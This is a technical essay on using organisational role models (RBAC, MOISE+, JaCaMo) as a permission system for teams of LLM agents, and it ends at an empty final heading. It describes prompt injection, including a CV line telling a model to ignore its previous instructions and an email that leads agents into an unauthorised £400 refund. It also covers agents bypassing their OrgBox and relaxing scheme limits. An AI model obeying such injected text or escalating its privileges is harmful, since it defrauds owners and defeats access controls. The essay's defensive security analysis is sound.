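# Organisational role models as a permission system for teams of LLM agents

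## What is least privilege, and why would agent roles help with it?

Least privilege is the computer security principle that each part of a system should hold only the rights its current job needs. Engineers have applied it to operating systems, databases and staff accounts for half a century. It is harder to apply to large language model (LLM) agents, which are programs that let an LLM choose actions and carry them out through tools. A tool call is an agent's request to run a function that reads or changes something outside the model, such as one that searches a mailbox or charges a card.

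*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a model that calls tools in a loop. Suppose a user asks an agent to find recent emails about an event, summarise them and save the summary. To carry out that one request, the model runs a search, retrieves emails and writes to disk, choosing each step as it goes.

Many systems use several agents at once. In a hypothetical online shop, one agent reads customer mail, sorts it and drafts replies, while another can issue refunds through the shop's payment provider. An orchestration framework (software that creates agents, gives them tools and passes work between them) connects the two, so when a customer writes about a broken kettle, the mail agent can pass the claim to the refund agent to settle. The owner has good reason to split the work this way, because anyone can write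 to the mail agent but nobody outside the shop should be able to move its money.

### Three principles from 1975

The classic statement of least privilege is in Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which lists eight design principles for protection mechanisms. Levchenko's *Principles* (2017) reproduces the original pages for a university security course. Three of the eight principles give a standard for judging agent frameworks.

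Least privilege is the principle that programs and users should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or a mistake. It also makes problems easier to investigate. If money goes missing from a shop where only one agent can issue refunds, the owner has one agent's records to go through.

The principle of fail-safe defaults is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Everyone starts with no access, and the rules list the exceptions. Saltzer and Schroeder argue that this makes mistakes easier to notice. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to lock out someone who should have access, and that person complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let in someone who should not have access, which may go unnoticed in normal use. A prompt that tells the refund agent what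 it must not do is a list of prohibitions, so it carries this risk.

The principle of complete mediation is that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." A system's mediation point is where it makes that check, before the action takes effect. The system also needs a reliable way to identify where each request came from. If it stores the results of earlier checks, it must update them whenever somebody's authority changes.

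Least privilege is hard to apply to LLM agents because they have no fixed purpose. The developer of a phone app knows what the app is for and can declare its permissions before anyone installs it. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a browser agent whose user wants it to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site for managing code. The agent should be able to open that issue and write in its comment box but have no access to anything else in the user's account, and nobody could have written that policy before the instruction arrived.

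With complete mediation, it is also hard to decide where to put the check. A browser agent's tools may be clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks cannot distinguish a refund from a search.

### Confused deputies, and what a team adds

The shop's most obvious weakness is prompt injection, in which an agent wrongly treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the interview.

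Web developers once had a problem that looks much the same, SQL injection, in which text typed into a form ran as a database command. They fixed it by making the database keep commands and data apart. David C doubts that LLMs will ever get an equivalent fix, because a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, and the owner's instructions and a stranger's email are both text. Training and careful marking of outside content can lower the odds that an attack succeeds, but David C's main advice is to treat the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" and use ordinary deterministic code to constrain what the system can do.

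The term "confused deputy" comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. A compiler there had the right to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics in one of them. Users could also give the compiler the name of a file for debugging output. One user gave it the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had the right to write there, and the debugging output replaced the billing records. A program is a confused deputy when it has more rights than its caller and the caller leads it to use them on the caller's behalf.

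The operating system checked that write, and the compiler had the right to make it, so checking every access is not enough by itself. The operating system could not determine whether the compiler was using its own authority or the user's, and the compiler had no way to specify which. Hardy recommended capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that identify an object and authorise the holder to use it. If users can give the compiler only tickets they already hold, they cannot direct it to write to the billing file.

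Suppose the shop receives an email from someone who never bought anything, with a hidden line saying that the sender is owed £400. The mail agent has no refund tool, so the owner appears to have followed least privilege. But the mail agent can still pass a plausible request to the refund agent. The refund agent acts on it, and because that agent is authorised to issue refunds, the payment provider receives a valid call. This is privilege escalation, in which an agent causes, directly or through another agent, an action it was not entitled to cause.

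When an agent works alone, an injected instruction can make it misuse only the tools it holds. In a team, the instruction can also reach the tools of any agent that acts on the first agent's requests, and then those of agents further along. Dividing the tools between agents therefore limits the damage much less than it seems to, unless there are also rules for what each agent may request from which others.

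David C relays a rule from an exchange between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. In a team, the lowered privileges would have to pass from agent to agent with the message. The mail agent's request would then have only a stranger's rights, and the refund would fail. Legitimate refunds would fail too, unless a separate check, for example against the order records, could restore the missing authority.

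### Roles as bundles of rights

Companies have long had to decide which employee may do what, and many do it with role-based access control (RBAC), a security model that gives permissions to roles and roles to users. NIST, the US standards agency, traces the formal model to a 1992 paper by David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn. Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, organised the idea into a family of models, and Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues (2001), in *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*, drafted a common standard. The parts are these:

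| Part | Definition | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| User | A person, or by extension an autonomous agent | The mail agent; the refund agent |
| Role | A job function, with its authority and responsibility | Mail clerk; refund clerk |
| Permission | Approval to perform an operation on an object | Read the inbox; refund an order |
| Session | A period in which one user activates some of its roles | The refund agent at work on one claim |
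| Role hierarchy | An ordering in which senior roles inherit the permissions of junior roles | A manager role that includes both clerks' permissions |
| Separation of duty | A limit on the roles that one user may combine | No agent both requests and approves a refund |

Let UA be a set of (user, role) pairs and PA a set of (permission, role) pairs. A session s belongs to one user, and its active roles, roles(s), must be among the roles that UA pairs with that user. The session has every permission p for which (p, r) is in PA for some r in roles(s). A role hierarchy adds the permissions of every role junior to an active role. Permissions in this model can only grant access, which fits well with fail-safe defaults.

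A separation-of-duty constraint is a pair (rs, n), where rs is a set of roles and n is at least 2. In the static version, no user may hold n or more of the roles in rs. A company could use this version to stop anyone from holding three of the four roles in its purchasing process. In the dynamic version, no session may have n or more of those roles active, so the same person can be a cashier and a cashier supervisor but cannot act as both at once. Ferraiolo and colleagues value the dynamic version because it keeps permissions from outlasting the task that needed them.

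Some of this carries over to LLM agents less well than the table suggests. In the base model, users decide which of their roles to activate, so a careful administrator can leave a powerful role switched off most of the day. If an LLM agent has the same choice, an injected instruction could lead it to switch the role on. Separation of duty is also weaker with agents. It works because fraud then takes two people, and Ferraiolo and colleagues advise choosing people with different skills or divergent interests to make collusion unlikely. Two agents that run on the same model don't offer that assurance, because one well-made message may fool both.

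RBAC is also only as strict as its configuration. Sandhu and colleagues say that it supports least privilege but cannot enforce it. If a security officer gives the mail clerk role the right to issue refunds, the system is badly configured but still valid RBAC. Their models also deliberately exclude two things that a team of agents needs. One is control over sequences of operations, such as the steps that turn a purchase requisition into a purchase order. The other is duties, meaning obligations to carry out a task, which Sandhu and colleagues thought needed more research. For a refund, somebody must have the duty to check the order, and the refund must come after that check.

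### Software organised like a company

At about the same time, another group of researchers was working on duties and the division of work, with little thought of security. Their field, agent-oriented software engineering, emerged around 2000 to build large distributed systems out of autonomous programs. Jennings (2000) made the case for it in *On agent-based software engineering*, and Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, also name Michael Wooldridge, Yoav Shoham, Katia Sycara and Victor Lesser among the founders of the wider field of multi-agent systems. These researchers' agents ran on beliefs, goals and plans that a developer had written explicitly, whereas an LLM agent's behaviour comes largely from its model's training. In Jennings's factory example, each part on the line has an agent that tries to get the part finished, and each machine has an agent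 that decides which parts to accept. The machine's agent can refuse a request, whereas an ordinary software object runs whatever public function another object calls.

Jennings acknowledges that, with this freedom, nobody can reliably predict how the agents will interact or what the whole system will do. Researchers responded by specifying the organisation separately from the agents. In *Organization of Multi-Agent Systems*, Abbas, Shaheen and Amin (2015) contrast this with designs that put every rule inside the individual agents, which exclude any agent that coordinates differently. In *Organisational Abstractions for the Analysis and Design of Multi-Agent Systems*, Zambonelli, Jennings and Wooldridge wanted to handle open systems, which unknown and self-interested agents may join. One of their examples is software for running a scientific conference, in which no agent may be both author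 and reviewer of the same paper. This rule is in effect separation of duty applied to each paper, and it does not fit inside the description of either role, so they make it a rule of the whole organisation.

### Three meanings of "role"

The word "role" has more than one sense, and the differences matter for security. In much LLM software, a role is a persona, a passage in the prompt telling the model that it is, say, a meticulous refund clerk. Bădică and colleagues call this the agent's profile and cite as examples AutoGen, MetaGPT and ChatDev, three systems for building teams of LLM agents. A persona influences what the model writes but cannot block a tool call, because it is just more text in the model's input, alongside the customer's email.

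In agent-oriented software engineering, a role is a position in an organisation. For Zambonelli and colleagues, this position defines the behaviour that others expect of an agent and the protocols it uses to interact with them. They add that the role helps determine which part of the environment the agent can sense and affect, which is already close to an access right. In role-based access control (RBAC), a role is a bundle of access rights. It may be named after a job, but access decisions depend only on its permissions.

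One agent can have a role in all three senses, and these roles can conflict. The shop's refund agent might have a prompt that calls it a junior clerk, a position below the manager, and a payment key that lets it empty the account. An attacker would care about the key because it gives access to the money.

The argument for deriving access rights from positions is that a team's designer already has to describe who does which job, in what order, and who answers to whom. If that description also specified which tools each agent may use and what it may request of other agents, an agent could gain rights when it starts a job and lose them when the job ends. This approach may transfer to LLMs because of a principle from Jacques Ferber's group, reported by Abbas and colleagues, that an organisational description should state what agents are to do without referring to their mental states. In principle,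 the same description could therefore apply whether an agent follows a developer's plans or uses a language model.

There are also reasons to doubt that roles would help. Jennings expressly set security aside, and a selfish factory agent is a milder problem than an agent that obeys instructions in the mail it receives. MOISE, an organisational model from this field, expresses permission to take on a goal, such as settling a complaint, whereas security requires permission to perform an action on a resource, such as paying £40 against one particular order. The question is whether MOISE, and JaCaMo, the agent programming platform that incorporates it, can turn a permitted goal into a short list of permitted tool calls and enforce that list at a mediation point outside the LLM.

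## What does a role permit and oblige in MOISE?

MOISE (Model of Organisation for multI-agent SystEms) is a way of describing how a team of agents is organised, separately from the agents' own code. The first version, presented by Mahdi Hannoun and colleagues in 2000, covered what each role is responsible for, how roles relate and how they form groups. It had no explicit plan for the whole team, and its description of the team's work depended heavily on that of the team's structure. In 2002, *A Model for the Structural, Functional, and Deontic Specification of Organizations* by Hübner, Sichman and Boissier extended it into MOISE+, which adds the plan and keeps it separate from the structure.

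An organisational specification in MOISE+ has a structural part, which lists the roles and groups, and a functional part, which breaks the team's goals into subgoals. A deontic part (deontic means "to do with duty") connects the two by stating which roles may or must work on which goals. A designer can therefore rewrite the team's plans and adjust only the deontic part. The current version, called Moise, comes with the JaCaMo platform.

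### The team: roles, groups and links

Hübner and colleagues explain the model with a soccer team, and *Moise tutorial* (Hübner, Sichman and Boissier, 2010) gives the full specification as a file that the software can load. The team has two subgroups. The defence needs one goalkeeper and exactly three backs, and the attack needs five middles (midfielders) and two attackers. One or two coaches belong to the team as a whole, and one player from either subgroup must also be the leader. These numbers are the cardinalities of the roles, and a group that meets them is "well formed".

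An agent can hold a role only inside a group. Roles inherit from one another, much as classes do in object-oriented programming. In a football team, back, middle, attacker and leader are sub-roles of player, and goalkeeper is a sub-role of back. *soc* is the top role, an abstract one that no agent can play. A rule about player therefore applies to everyone on the pitch, and a rule about *soc* also applies to the coach.

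Links give the agents in one role rights towards the agents in another. With an acquaintance link (acq), an agent may hold information about the others. With a communication link (com), it may send them messages, and with an authority link (aut), it may control them. Each link implies the weaker ones:

link(a, b, aut) ⇒ link(a, b, com) ⇒ link(a, b, acq)

The coach has authority over players, so he may also talk to them and know who they are. The players have only an acquaintance link to the coach, so they may know who he is but have no right to speak to him. A sub-role inherits the links of its parent role, both those that start from the parent and those that point to it. If the club adds a winger role under player, the coach therefore has authority over wingers too. A link can also be limited to one group. For example, the goalkeeper has authority only over the backs in his own defence.

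The communication link is the closest thing in MOISE to a rule about which LLM agents may make requests of which others. *Organização de Sistemas Multiagentes* (Hübner and Sichman, 2003), a longer account of the model in Portuguese, gives two designs for a group that selects postgraduate students. In the stricter one, a candidate can talk only to the secretary, so nothing a candidate writes goes straight to the selection committee. The online shop could similarly route customers' mail through one agent. But the link doesn't limit what a message may contain, so an agent that may message the refund agent may ask it for anything.

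### The plan: schemes and missions

The functional part consists of schemes. A scheme is a tree with a collective goal at the root, which plans break down into subgoals. There are three operators for building a plan:

- Sequence: "g1 = g2, g3" means that the team achieves g1 by achieving g2 and then g3.
- Choice: "g1 = g2 | g3" means that the team achieves g1 by achieving exactly one of the two.
- Parallel: "g1 = g2 ‖ g3" means that the team achieves g1 by achieving both, in any order or at once.

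Hübner and Sichman's 2003 definition of the parallel operator requires only one of the subgoals to be achieved, whereas the 2002 definition requires both. If the subgoals were "the order exists" and "the amount is right", the 2003 definition would allow a refund after only one of the checks.

A mission is a set of goals from a scheme that an agent commits to as a bundle. The soccer team has a rehearsed move called the side attack, which Hübner, Sichman and Boissier (2005), in *S-Moise+*, divide into three missions:

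| Mission | Its goals | Role | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | Get the ball; go towards the opponents' field; kick the ball to the agent on m2 | Back | Permission |
| m2 | Take up a place in midfield; go to the opponents' back line; kick the ball into the goal area | Middle | Obligation |
| m3 | Take up a place in the opponents' goal area; shoot | Attacker | Obligation |

All three missions also include the root goal, scoring. The sequence operator determines when an agent may pursue each goal. The agent on m2 should take up its place in midfield only after a teammate has the ball, and run to the back line only after the ball has reached it. Missions also have cardinalities, and each of these three takes exactly one agent.

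MOISE+ can express both order and duty, which Sandhu and colleagues left out of role-based access control (RBAC). The shop could write a scheme in which "the claim matches an order" comes before "the customer has the money back", assign the two goals to different missions, and oblige a different role to take on each. A designer can also rank missions, so that an agent with two missions must put the preferred one first, for example continuing an attack before dealing with a substitution.

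### What a permission covers

The deontic part has two kinds of statement. The first, per(r, m, t), means that an agent in role r may commit to mission m during the periods t. The second, obl(r, m, t), means that the agent must commit to m during those periods. In Hübner and Sichman's example, the chair of the selection committee has permission to start the admissions process, but only in February.

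A permission in MOISE+ is a right to commit to a mission. It doesn't name an action or a resource, as an RBAC permission to refund order 1182 would. A mission contains goals, and a goal is a state of the world, such as "the ball is in the attack field". Hübner and Sichman say explicitly that a mission fixes the result and leaves the means open. If the scheme has no plan for a goal, the agent has to find its own way to achieve it. The agent may also delegate the work. In their example, a candidate can ask somebody else to take the application to the post office, as long as it gets there.

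In soccer, only the goalkeeper may handle the ball, and only in his own penalty area. The soccer specification omits this rule, and MOISE+ has no natural place for such rules about actions on a resource. A back who commits to m1 takes on the goal "get the ball". If he picks the ball up with his hands, he achieves that goal without breaking any norm in the specification.

Hübner and Sichman write that the deontic part also puts no limit on an agent's local goals, or on collective goals that the designer left out of the specification. An agent may not commit to a mission unless a norm permits it, which is the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, but it may do anything else it is able to do. If the shop's mail agent has a tool that deletes orders, no norm about missions will stop it from using that tool.

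Hübner and Sichman deliberately left agents this freedom. They picture an organisation as a boundary around the agents' possible behaviour, and they advise against drawing it so tightly that it permits only behaviour that serves the team's purpose. If circumstances change, that behaviour may stop working, and the agents will have no permitted alternative. Designers who apply least privilege accept that risk in order to limit damage. That aim conflicts with flexibility, which MOISE+ prioritises.

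The model does define precisely when an agent has a right to work on something. An agent can use a permission only if somebody has started an instance of the scheme and the agent holds the right role in a group responsible for that instance. A refund clerk whose group has no open complaint has no mission to commit to. If the shop could connect missions to tool calls, it could tie its refund tool to a particular complaint and withdraw it when the complaint closed.

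### Compatibility as separation of duty

An agent that already has one role may take another only if the two are compatible. Two different roles are incompatible unless the designer declares them compatible or the model's rules make them so. This is a good default for security because it is fail-safe. In the tutorial, the goalkeeper role becomes vacant and Edmilson, a back, tries to take it, but the software blocks him because his role is not compatible with goalkeeper.

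The 2002 and 2003 definitions also let the designer set the scope of compatibility between roles. In Hübner and Sichman's school, a teacher cannot be a student in the same class but can be a student in another. Scope could also express the rule from Zambonelli and colleagues' conference software that nobody may review their own paper. Each paper would have its own group, and the author and reviewer roles would be compatible only across groups. RBAC's separation-of-duty constraints apply to a user or a session, so they don't express this rule as directly.

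The trouble is that compatibility is transitive. Suppose that the designer of a software team declares that a coder may also be a tester, and that a tester may also be a reviewer. Each declaration is reasonable by itself. Together they give:

compatible(coder, tester) ∧ compatible(tester, reviewer) ⇒ compatible(coder, reviewer)

One agent may now write code and approve it, which separation of duty should prevent. The designer cannot add an exception, because MOISE+ has no statement that makes two roles incompatible. The only remedy within the group is to withdraw one of the two declarations, which also removes a harmless combination. In RBAC, the constraint ({coder, reviewer}, 2) forbids only the coder-reviewer pair.

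MOISE+ also cannot forbid a combination of three or more roles while allowing every pair within it, because it compares roles two at a time. The purchasing company in the previous section wanted nobody to hold three of its four roles, but if every pair is compatible, one agent may hold all four.

These consequences are hard to foresee, even in the soccer team. Its file declares that backs and leaders are compatible in both directions. Goalkeeper is a sub-role of back, so a leader may also be the goalkeeper, as Hübner and colleagues noted in 2005. Since a back may be a leader, it follows by transitivity that a back may also be the goalkeeper, so Edmilson should have been given the goalkeeper role.

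*Moise specifications* (Hübner, 2013), a draft that formally defines the implemented version, includes both of the rules in that argument. It also contains a sample of the program that the software generates from a specification. That program would not derive the same conclusion, because its transitivity rule calls itself with no starting case and so never succeeds. The program is safer than the definition here, but only by accident. Anyone who relies on compatibility for security would have to test their installed version.

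The 2013 definition is also narrower in that it covers only roles within a single group, and Hübner lists compatibility between groups as something still to add. Under that definition, if a company puts its coders in one group and its reviewers in another, the default does not stop the same agent from joining both.

### Sub-roles can only gain rights

Permissions and obligations pass from a role to its sub-roles. If r′ is a sub-role of r, then:

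per(r, m, t) ⇒ per(r′, m, t)

obl(r, m, t) ⇒ obl(r′, m, t)

In the tutorial, Marcos, the goalkeeper, tries to commit to mission m1. No norm mentions goalkeepers, but backs have permission for m1 and goalkeeper is a sub-role of back, so Marcos has permission too. The software rejects his commitment only because m1 is limited to one agent and Lucio has already committed to it.

A sub-role can add to what it inherits but cannot remove any of it, so a designer can't use a sub-role to narrow an existing role. Suppose the shop wants a trainee refund clerk who may look into claims but not settle them. If the designer makes the trainee a sub-role of refund clerk, the trainee inherits the right to settle. The designer can avoid this by putting the few shared rights in a general role and the full clerk's extra rights in a sub-role of it. A role can also have several parents. In Hübner and Sichman's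 example, the postgraduate student role inherits from both student and researcher, and so has every permission of both.

A mistake near the top of the tree affects the most roles. If a designer gives a permission to *soc*, every role in the organisation inherits it, including roles added years later. Like other excess rights, the unneeded permissions may go unnoticed.

The inheritance formula in Hübner's 2013 draft contains an error. As printed, it passes norms upwards, from a sub-role to the more general role, so a programmer who followed it literally would give every back the goalkeeper's permissions. The sample program passes norms downwards, as in 2002.

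### Duties that carry rights

The model has one more rule about norms:

obl(r, m, t) ⇒ per(r, m, t)

Anyone who assigns an agent an obligation also gives it permission, since it would be absurd to oblige an agent to do something that it may not do. A designer who reviews only the permissions in a specification will therefore miss some of what the agents may do. In the side attack, the designer would find only one entry, the back's permission for m1.

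The most important of these rights is the right to start a scheme. An agent may create an instance of a scheme if it has permission for the mission that contains the root goal. In the 2002 version of the team, mission m7 contains only the root goal, and only the goalkeeper has permission for it. When he starts the attack, the other norms take effect, and backs must commit to m1, middles to m2 and m3, attackers to m4 and m5, and the leader to m6.

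The leader has authority over every player, including the goalkeeper, but the goalkeeper can put the leader under an obligation by starting a scheme. The goalkeeper needs no authority or communication link to do this, because the deontic rules do not refer to links. Hübner and colleagues intended this effect. They write that starting a scheme gives an agent "a kind of social power", and Hübner and Sichman compare it to a teacher setting an exam, which obliges the students to sit it.

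In the shop, this power could allow privilege escalation. Suppose the owner gives the mail agent the right to start a complaint scheme, in which the refund agent must take on the mission of repaying the customer. An email with a hidden instruction then leads the mail agent to start the scheme for someone who never bought anything. The organisation's rules now oblige the refund agent to pay, even if the owner has removed the mail agent's communication link to it.

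The sequence operator can limit this, because the owner can place a check of the order records before the payment and give that check to a role that reads no customer mail. But the agent that creates a scheme also names the groups responsible for it, and the 2005 version of the model does not restrict which types of group the agent may name. This makes the problem worse, because an attacker who controls that agent can choose whom to oblige among the groups whose roles have duties in the scheme.

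The right to start a scheme can easily spread to several roles. In the 2005 side attack, all three missions include the root goal, so all three roles may start the attack. The middles and attackers have this right only because they are obliged to take part. The designer can avoid this by putting the root goal in its own mission, as in 2002, and giving only one role permission for that mission.

### Conditions and deadlines in the 2013 version

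By 2013, a norm in MOISE had become a tuple ⟨id, c, r, d, m, ttf⟩. When condition c holds, an agent in role r is permitted or obliged (d) to commit to mission m before the deadline ttf. In Hübner's example of a team writing a paper, if a writer does not take on the bibliography in time, the editor must commit within three hours to the mission of imposing a sanction.

In the generated program, a norm's condition affects only duties. For every norm, whether permission or obligation, the program records an unconditional fact that the role may take on the mission. The editor in Hübner's example may therefore commit to the sanction mission even if every writer has met every deadline. Likewise, if the shop permitted the refund agent to take on the payment only after another agent had matched the claim to an order, the program would let the refund agent take it on before the match.

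The time limit also changed meaning, from the periods in which a permission was valid in 2002 to the deadline for acting on an obligation in 2013. Restricting the committee chair to opening admissions in February would now require a condition, but the test for whether an agent may commit does not include conditions.

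## What do MOISE and JaCaMo enforce, and what do they leave unchecked?

A written organisation restrains agents only if some software checks their behaviour against it. According to Moise's project page, its platform "enforces that the agents follow the specification". The platform enforces rules about the organisation itself, such as who may take a role, commit to a mission or report a goal as achieved. It doesn't check what agents do to anything else, including the orders and money in the online shop.

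### One request in the 2005 middleware

S-Moise+ is middleware, a layer of software between the agents and the network that carries their messages. Each agent has an OrgBox, an interface through which it sends messages, asks about the organisation and requests changes to it. An agent called the OrgManager keeps the official record of the groups, the running schemes, each agent's roles and missions, and the state of each goal.

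Suppose the soccer team has started a side attack and a back already has the ball. Lucio plays in midfield, so his role obliges him to take on mission m2. His OrgBox sends the OrgManager a request to commit him to m2 in this particular attack. As Hübner and colleagues describe it, the OrgManager then tests three preconditions:

1. The scheme has not finished.
2. Lucio has a role in a group responsible for the scheme.
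3. The specification permits or obliges that role to take on m2.

If all three hold, the OrgManager records the commitment. It also works out which of Lucio's goals are open, meaning the sequence lets him pursue them now. Once the ball has reached him in midfield, the OrgManager notifies his OrgBox that he may run to the back line. The agents' developers don't have to write messages to coordinate the move.

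The OrgManager mediates access to missions. It is separate from the agent that makes the request, looks up roles in its own records and refuses anything that the specification doesn't allow. Lucio can't take on the attackers' mission by claiming to be an attacker. He might manage it by claiming to be a different agent, though, because Hübner and colleagues describe no way for the OrgManager to verify who sent a request. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a reliable way to identify the source of every request.

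Messages between agents get weaker protection. The OrgBox lets an agent write only to agents with which its role has a communication link, but this check runs on the sender's side. An agent can skip its OrgBox and use the network directly, through a standard agent message language, and Hübner and colleagues acknowledge that the communication rule then no longer holds. If the shop's mail agent could run its own network commands, an injected instruction could lead it to bypass its OrgBox and write to the refund agent.

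S-Moise+ doesn't enforce authority links. Hübner and colleagues thought enforcing them would probably require changing how the agents reason, and left that work aside. A check outside the agents can hardly make a back obey his goalkeeper. For the shop, the greater danger is an agent that obeys too readily. Since the middleware doesn't label orders as authorised or unauthorised, a refund agent can't use the authority link to decide whose orders to ignore.

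### From preconditions to a normative program

Five years later, the checks had moved out of the OrgManager. In *From Organisation Specification to Normative Programming in Multi-Agent Organisations*, Hübner, Boissier and Bordini (2010) automatically translate a MOISE specification into executable norms. They write the norms in their own small language, NPL (Normative Programming Language), and use the name NOPL (Normative Organisation Programming Language) for the programs that express MOISE organisations.

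Each running group or scheme now has its own artifact, a shared object whose operations are the actions available to agents. An interpreter inside the artifact runs the NOPL program for that type of group or scheme. Hübner and colleagues wanted to experiment with the meaning of the model, and a translation rule is easier to change than a large Java program. Hübner (2015) says in the slides for a talk, *Normative Programming*, that 80% of the platform's code is written in NOPL.

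An NPL norm has a condition and a consequence. The 2010 version allows two kinds of consequence. *obligation(a, r, g, d)* means that agent a must bring about state g before deadline d, for reason r. *fail(r)* means that the situation in the condition is unacceptable, and the operation that produced it fails.

The norm that controls commitments is called mission_permission. This is the version in Hübner's 2013 draft, with the variable names written out:

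```
norm mission_permission:
    committed(Agent, Mission, Scheme) &
    not (mission_role(Mission, Role) &
         responsible(Group, Scheme) &
         fplay(Agent, Role, Group))
    -> fail(mission_permission(Agent, Mission, Scheme)).
```

In words, a commitment to a mission fails unless the agent holds a role that allows it to take on that mission, in a group responsible for the scheme. *mission_role* covers both permissions and obligations, and *fplay* also counts agents that hold a sub-role of the given role.

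The 2010 version of the norm left out one term, the responsible group, so the right role in any group was enough. If the shop had a separate refund team for each country, a clerk on the French team could have committed to settling a German complaint. Nothing in the designer's own specification would have revealed this gap. The OrgManager checked the responsible group in 2005, and the 2013 norm checks it again.

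When an agent calls an operation such as "commit to mission", the artifact goes through these steps:

1. It saves a copy of its current state.
2. It carries out the operation.
3. It runs the norms on the new state.
4. If any norm produces a failure, it restores the saved copy and tells the agent that the operation failed. Otherwise, it keeps the new state and updates the list of obligations.

The artifact handles one operation at a time, so no other operation can interfere between steps 2 and 4. Acting first and checking afterwards works as well as checking first for records inside the artifact. It would be useless for a refund, because the payment provider would have sent the £400 by the time the norms ran, and restoring the artifact's saved state would not bring the money back.

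### What the program checks

Hübner's 2013 draft lists the norms that apply to each operation. By default, they block the following:

| Operation | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Adopt a role | The group doesn't include the role, the role already has its maximum number of agents, or the agent has an incompatible role |
| Leave a role | A group responsible for a scheme would no longer be well formed |
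| Make a group responsible for a scheme | The group is not well formed |
| Commit to a mission | No role of the agent allows it, or the mission already has its maximum number of agents |
| Leave a mission | Some of its goals are not yet satisfied |
| Report a goal as achieved | The agent has not committed to a mission with that goal, or earlier goals are still open |

None of these norms concerns links. Hübner notes that the translation doesn't cover every element of the model. The program he generates from a sample organisation has no rule about authority or communication, although the OrgBox had applied a communication rule, imperfectly, in 2005. In the shop, a specification that gives the mail agent no communication link to the refund agent would therefore not produce a norm that stops the mail agent from messaging it.

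The rules for leaving a role also matter, because a security officer needs to withdraw rights as well as grant them. In S-Moise+, an agent could leave a role only after finishing the role's missions. The 2013 draft has no such condition. If one of two refund agents leaves its role halfway through a complaint, it is still committed to the mission but no longer has a role that allows the commitment.

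On a literal reading of the norms, every later operation on that scheme would fail, because the resulting state would still contain the forbidden commitment. The agent couldn't drop the mission, since its goals are unfinished. Somebody would have to give the agent its role back before the work could continue. Nobody gains any rights this way, but an owner who removed a compromised agent from its role would also freeze the complaint that agent was working on.

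### Blocking an act or responding to it

The norms in the table use regimentation, which makes a forbidden act impossible. Enforcement by sanction instead allows the violation to happen, and somebody responds to it. Hübner and colleagues illustrate the difference with a conference that accepts papers of up to 16 pages. Under regimentation, the system blocks the submission of a 17-page paper. Under enforcement by sanction, the author can submit the paper, and the chair has a duty to decide whether to accept it.

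Regimentation is the default for the properties in the table, and it is the safer choice. A designer can replace it by adding one line to the specification, a norm that names the property and gives somebody a duty to respond to violations. Hübner's sample organisation, a team that writes papers, does this for role compatibility. An agent that takes two incompatible roles gets both, and the editor then has 30 minutes to commit to the mission of imposing a sanction. In the shop, the same change would mean that separation of duty was enforced only after a breach, and an agent that could both request and approve refunds might do a lot of damage in half an hour.

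In 2010, a developer could weaken mission_permission in the same way without changing the specification, because a parameter of the translator program set whether a violation caused a failure or created a duty to respond. With identical specifications, one shop could block unauthorised commitments while another only reported them to a manager. An auditor therefore needs to read the generated program as well as the specification.

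Sanctions also depend on an agent or the environment to carry them out. In the current language, a norm can have sanction rules that apply once an obligation ends, such as a fine for missing a deadline. According to Moise's NPL documentation, the interpreter only produces the fact that a sanction is due.

The platform also cannot make an agent fulfil a duty, because undoing operations does not make an agent act. The platform's documentation includes a sample agent, Carol, who accepts the obligation to help write a paper's sections. When she is obliged to take on any other mission, her code prints a message saying that she is ignoring it. If nobody responds to that, the duty goes unfulfilled.

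Hübner's 2015 slides give the example of an auction in which a winning bidder who doesn't pay is fined. The threat of a fine makes sense for a program written to protect the money it manages. It is much less likely to deter an LLM agent that has mistaken a customer's email for an instruction. In that case, the useful part of enforcement is detecting the violation, which could prompt a person to suspend the agent or reverse a payment.

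Hübner and colleagues recommend regimentation for norms whose violation would put the organisation at serious risk. By that standard, the shop should block unauthorised refunds but could let a manager deal with late replies. Choosing between the two strategies isn't always this easy, and Hübner still listed it as an open issue in 2015.

The term "prohibition" can also mislead. Later versions of NPL have prohibitions as a third kind of consequence, and Moise's release notes recommend them for properties that the designer does not want to regiment. In Hübner's slides, a prohibition becomes "unfulfilled" when the forbidden state comes about. This records the violation but doesn't prevent it, so a designer who wants to stop an agent has to write *fail* instead.

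### Permission by omission

Hübner and colleagues write that in NPL "permissions are defined by omission". An act is allowed unless some norm makes it fail, which is the reverse of fail-safe defaults.

MOISE itself has a fail-safe default for missions, so the translation has to reconcile the two. It turns each of the designer's permissions into a *mission_role* fact rather than a norm. A single generic norm, *mission_permission*, then enforces the entire default by making any commitment without such a fact fail.

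If a programmer modifying the translator accidentally drops that norm, every agent can commit to every mission in the organisation. Saltzer and Schroeder expected this kind of mistake to go unnoticed, because ordinary work continues as before.

NPL's open default applies to anything the translation doesn't cover. According to Moise's release notes, designers have been able to add their own NPL norms to a specification since version 0.10, including norms that end in *fail*. They can also load any NPL program into a new artifact, the NormativeBoard. In principle, a designer could therefore write a closed default for other acts too. But the interpreter only reads facts and derives new ones. Other software has to supply a fact such as "agent A is about to refund order 1182", wait for the result, and act on it.

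The same release let the owner of a running group or scheme change its limits, such as the number of agents a role or mission may have. In the documentation's example, an agent named Bob creates the group and then makes himself its owner. If the shop's mail agent became the owner of a complaint scheme in this way, it could relax limits the designer had set. A cautious designer would reserve ownership for an agent that doesn't read customers' mail.

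### Goals that count as achieved on an agent's word

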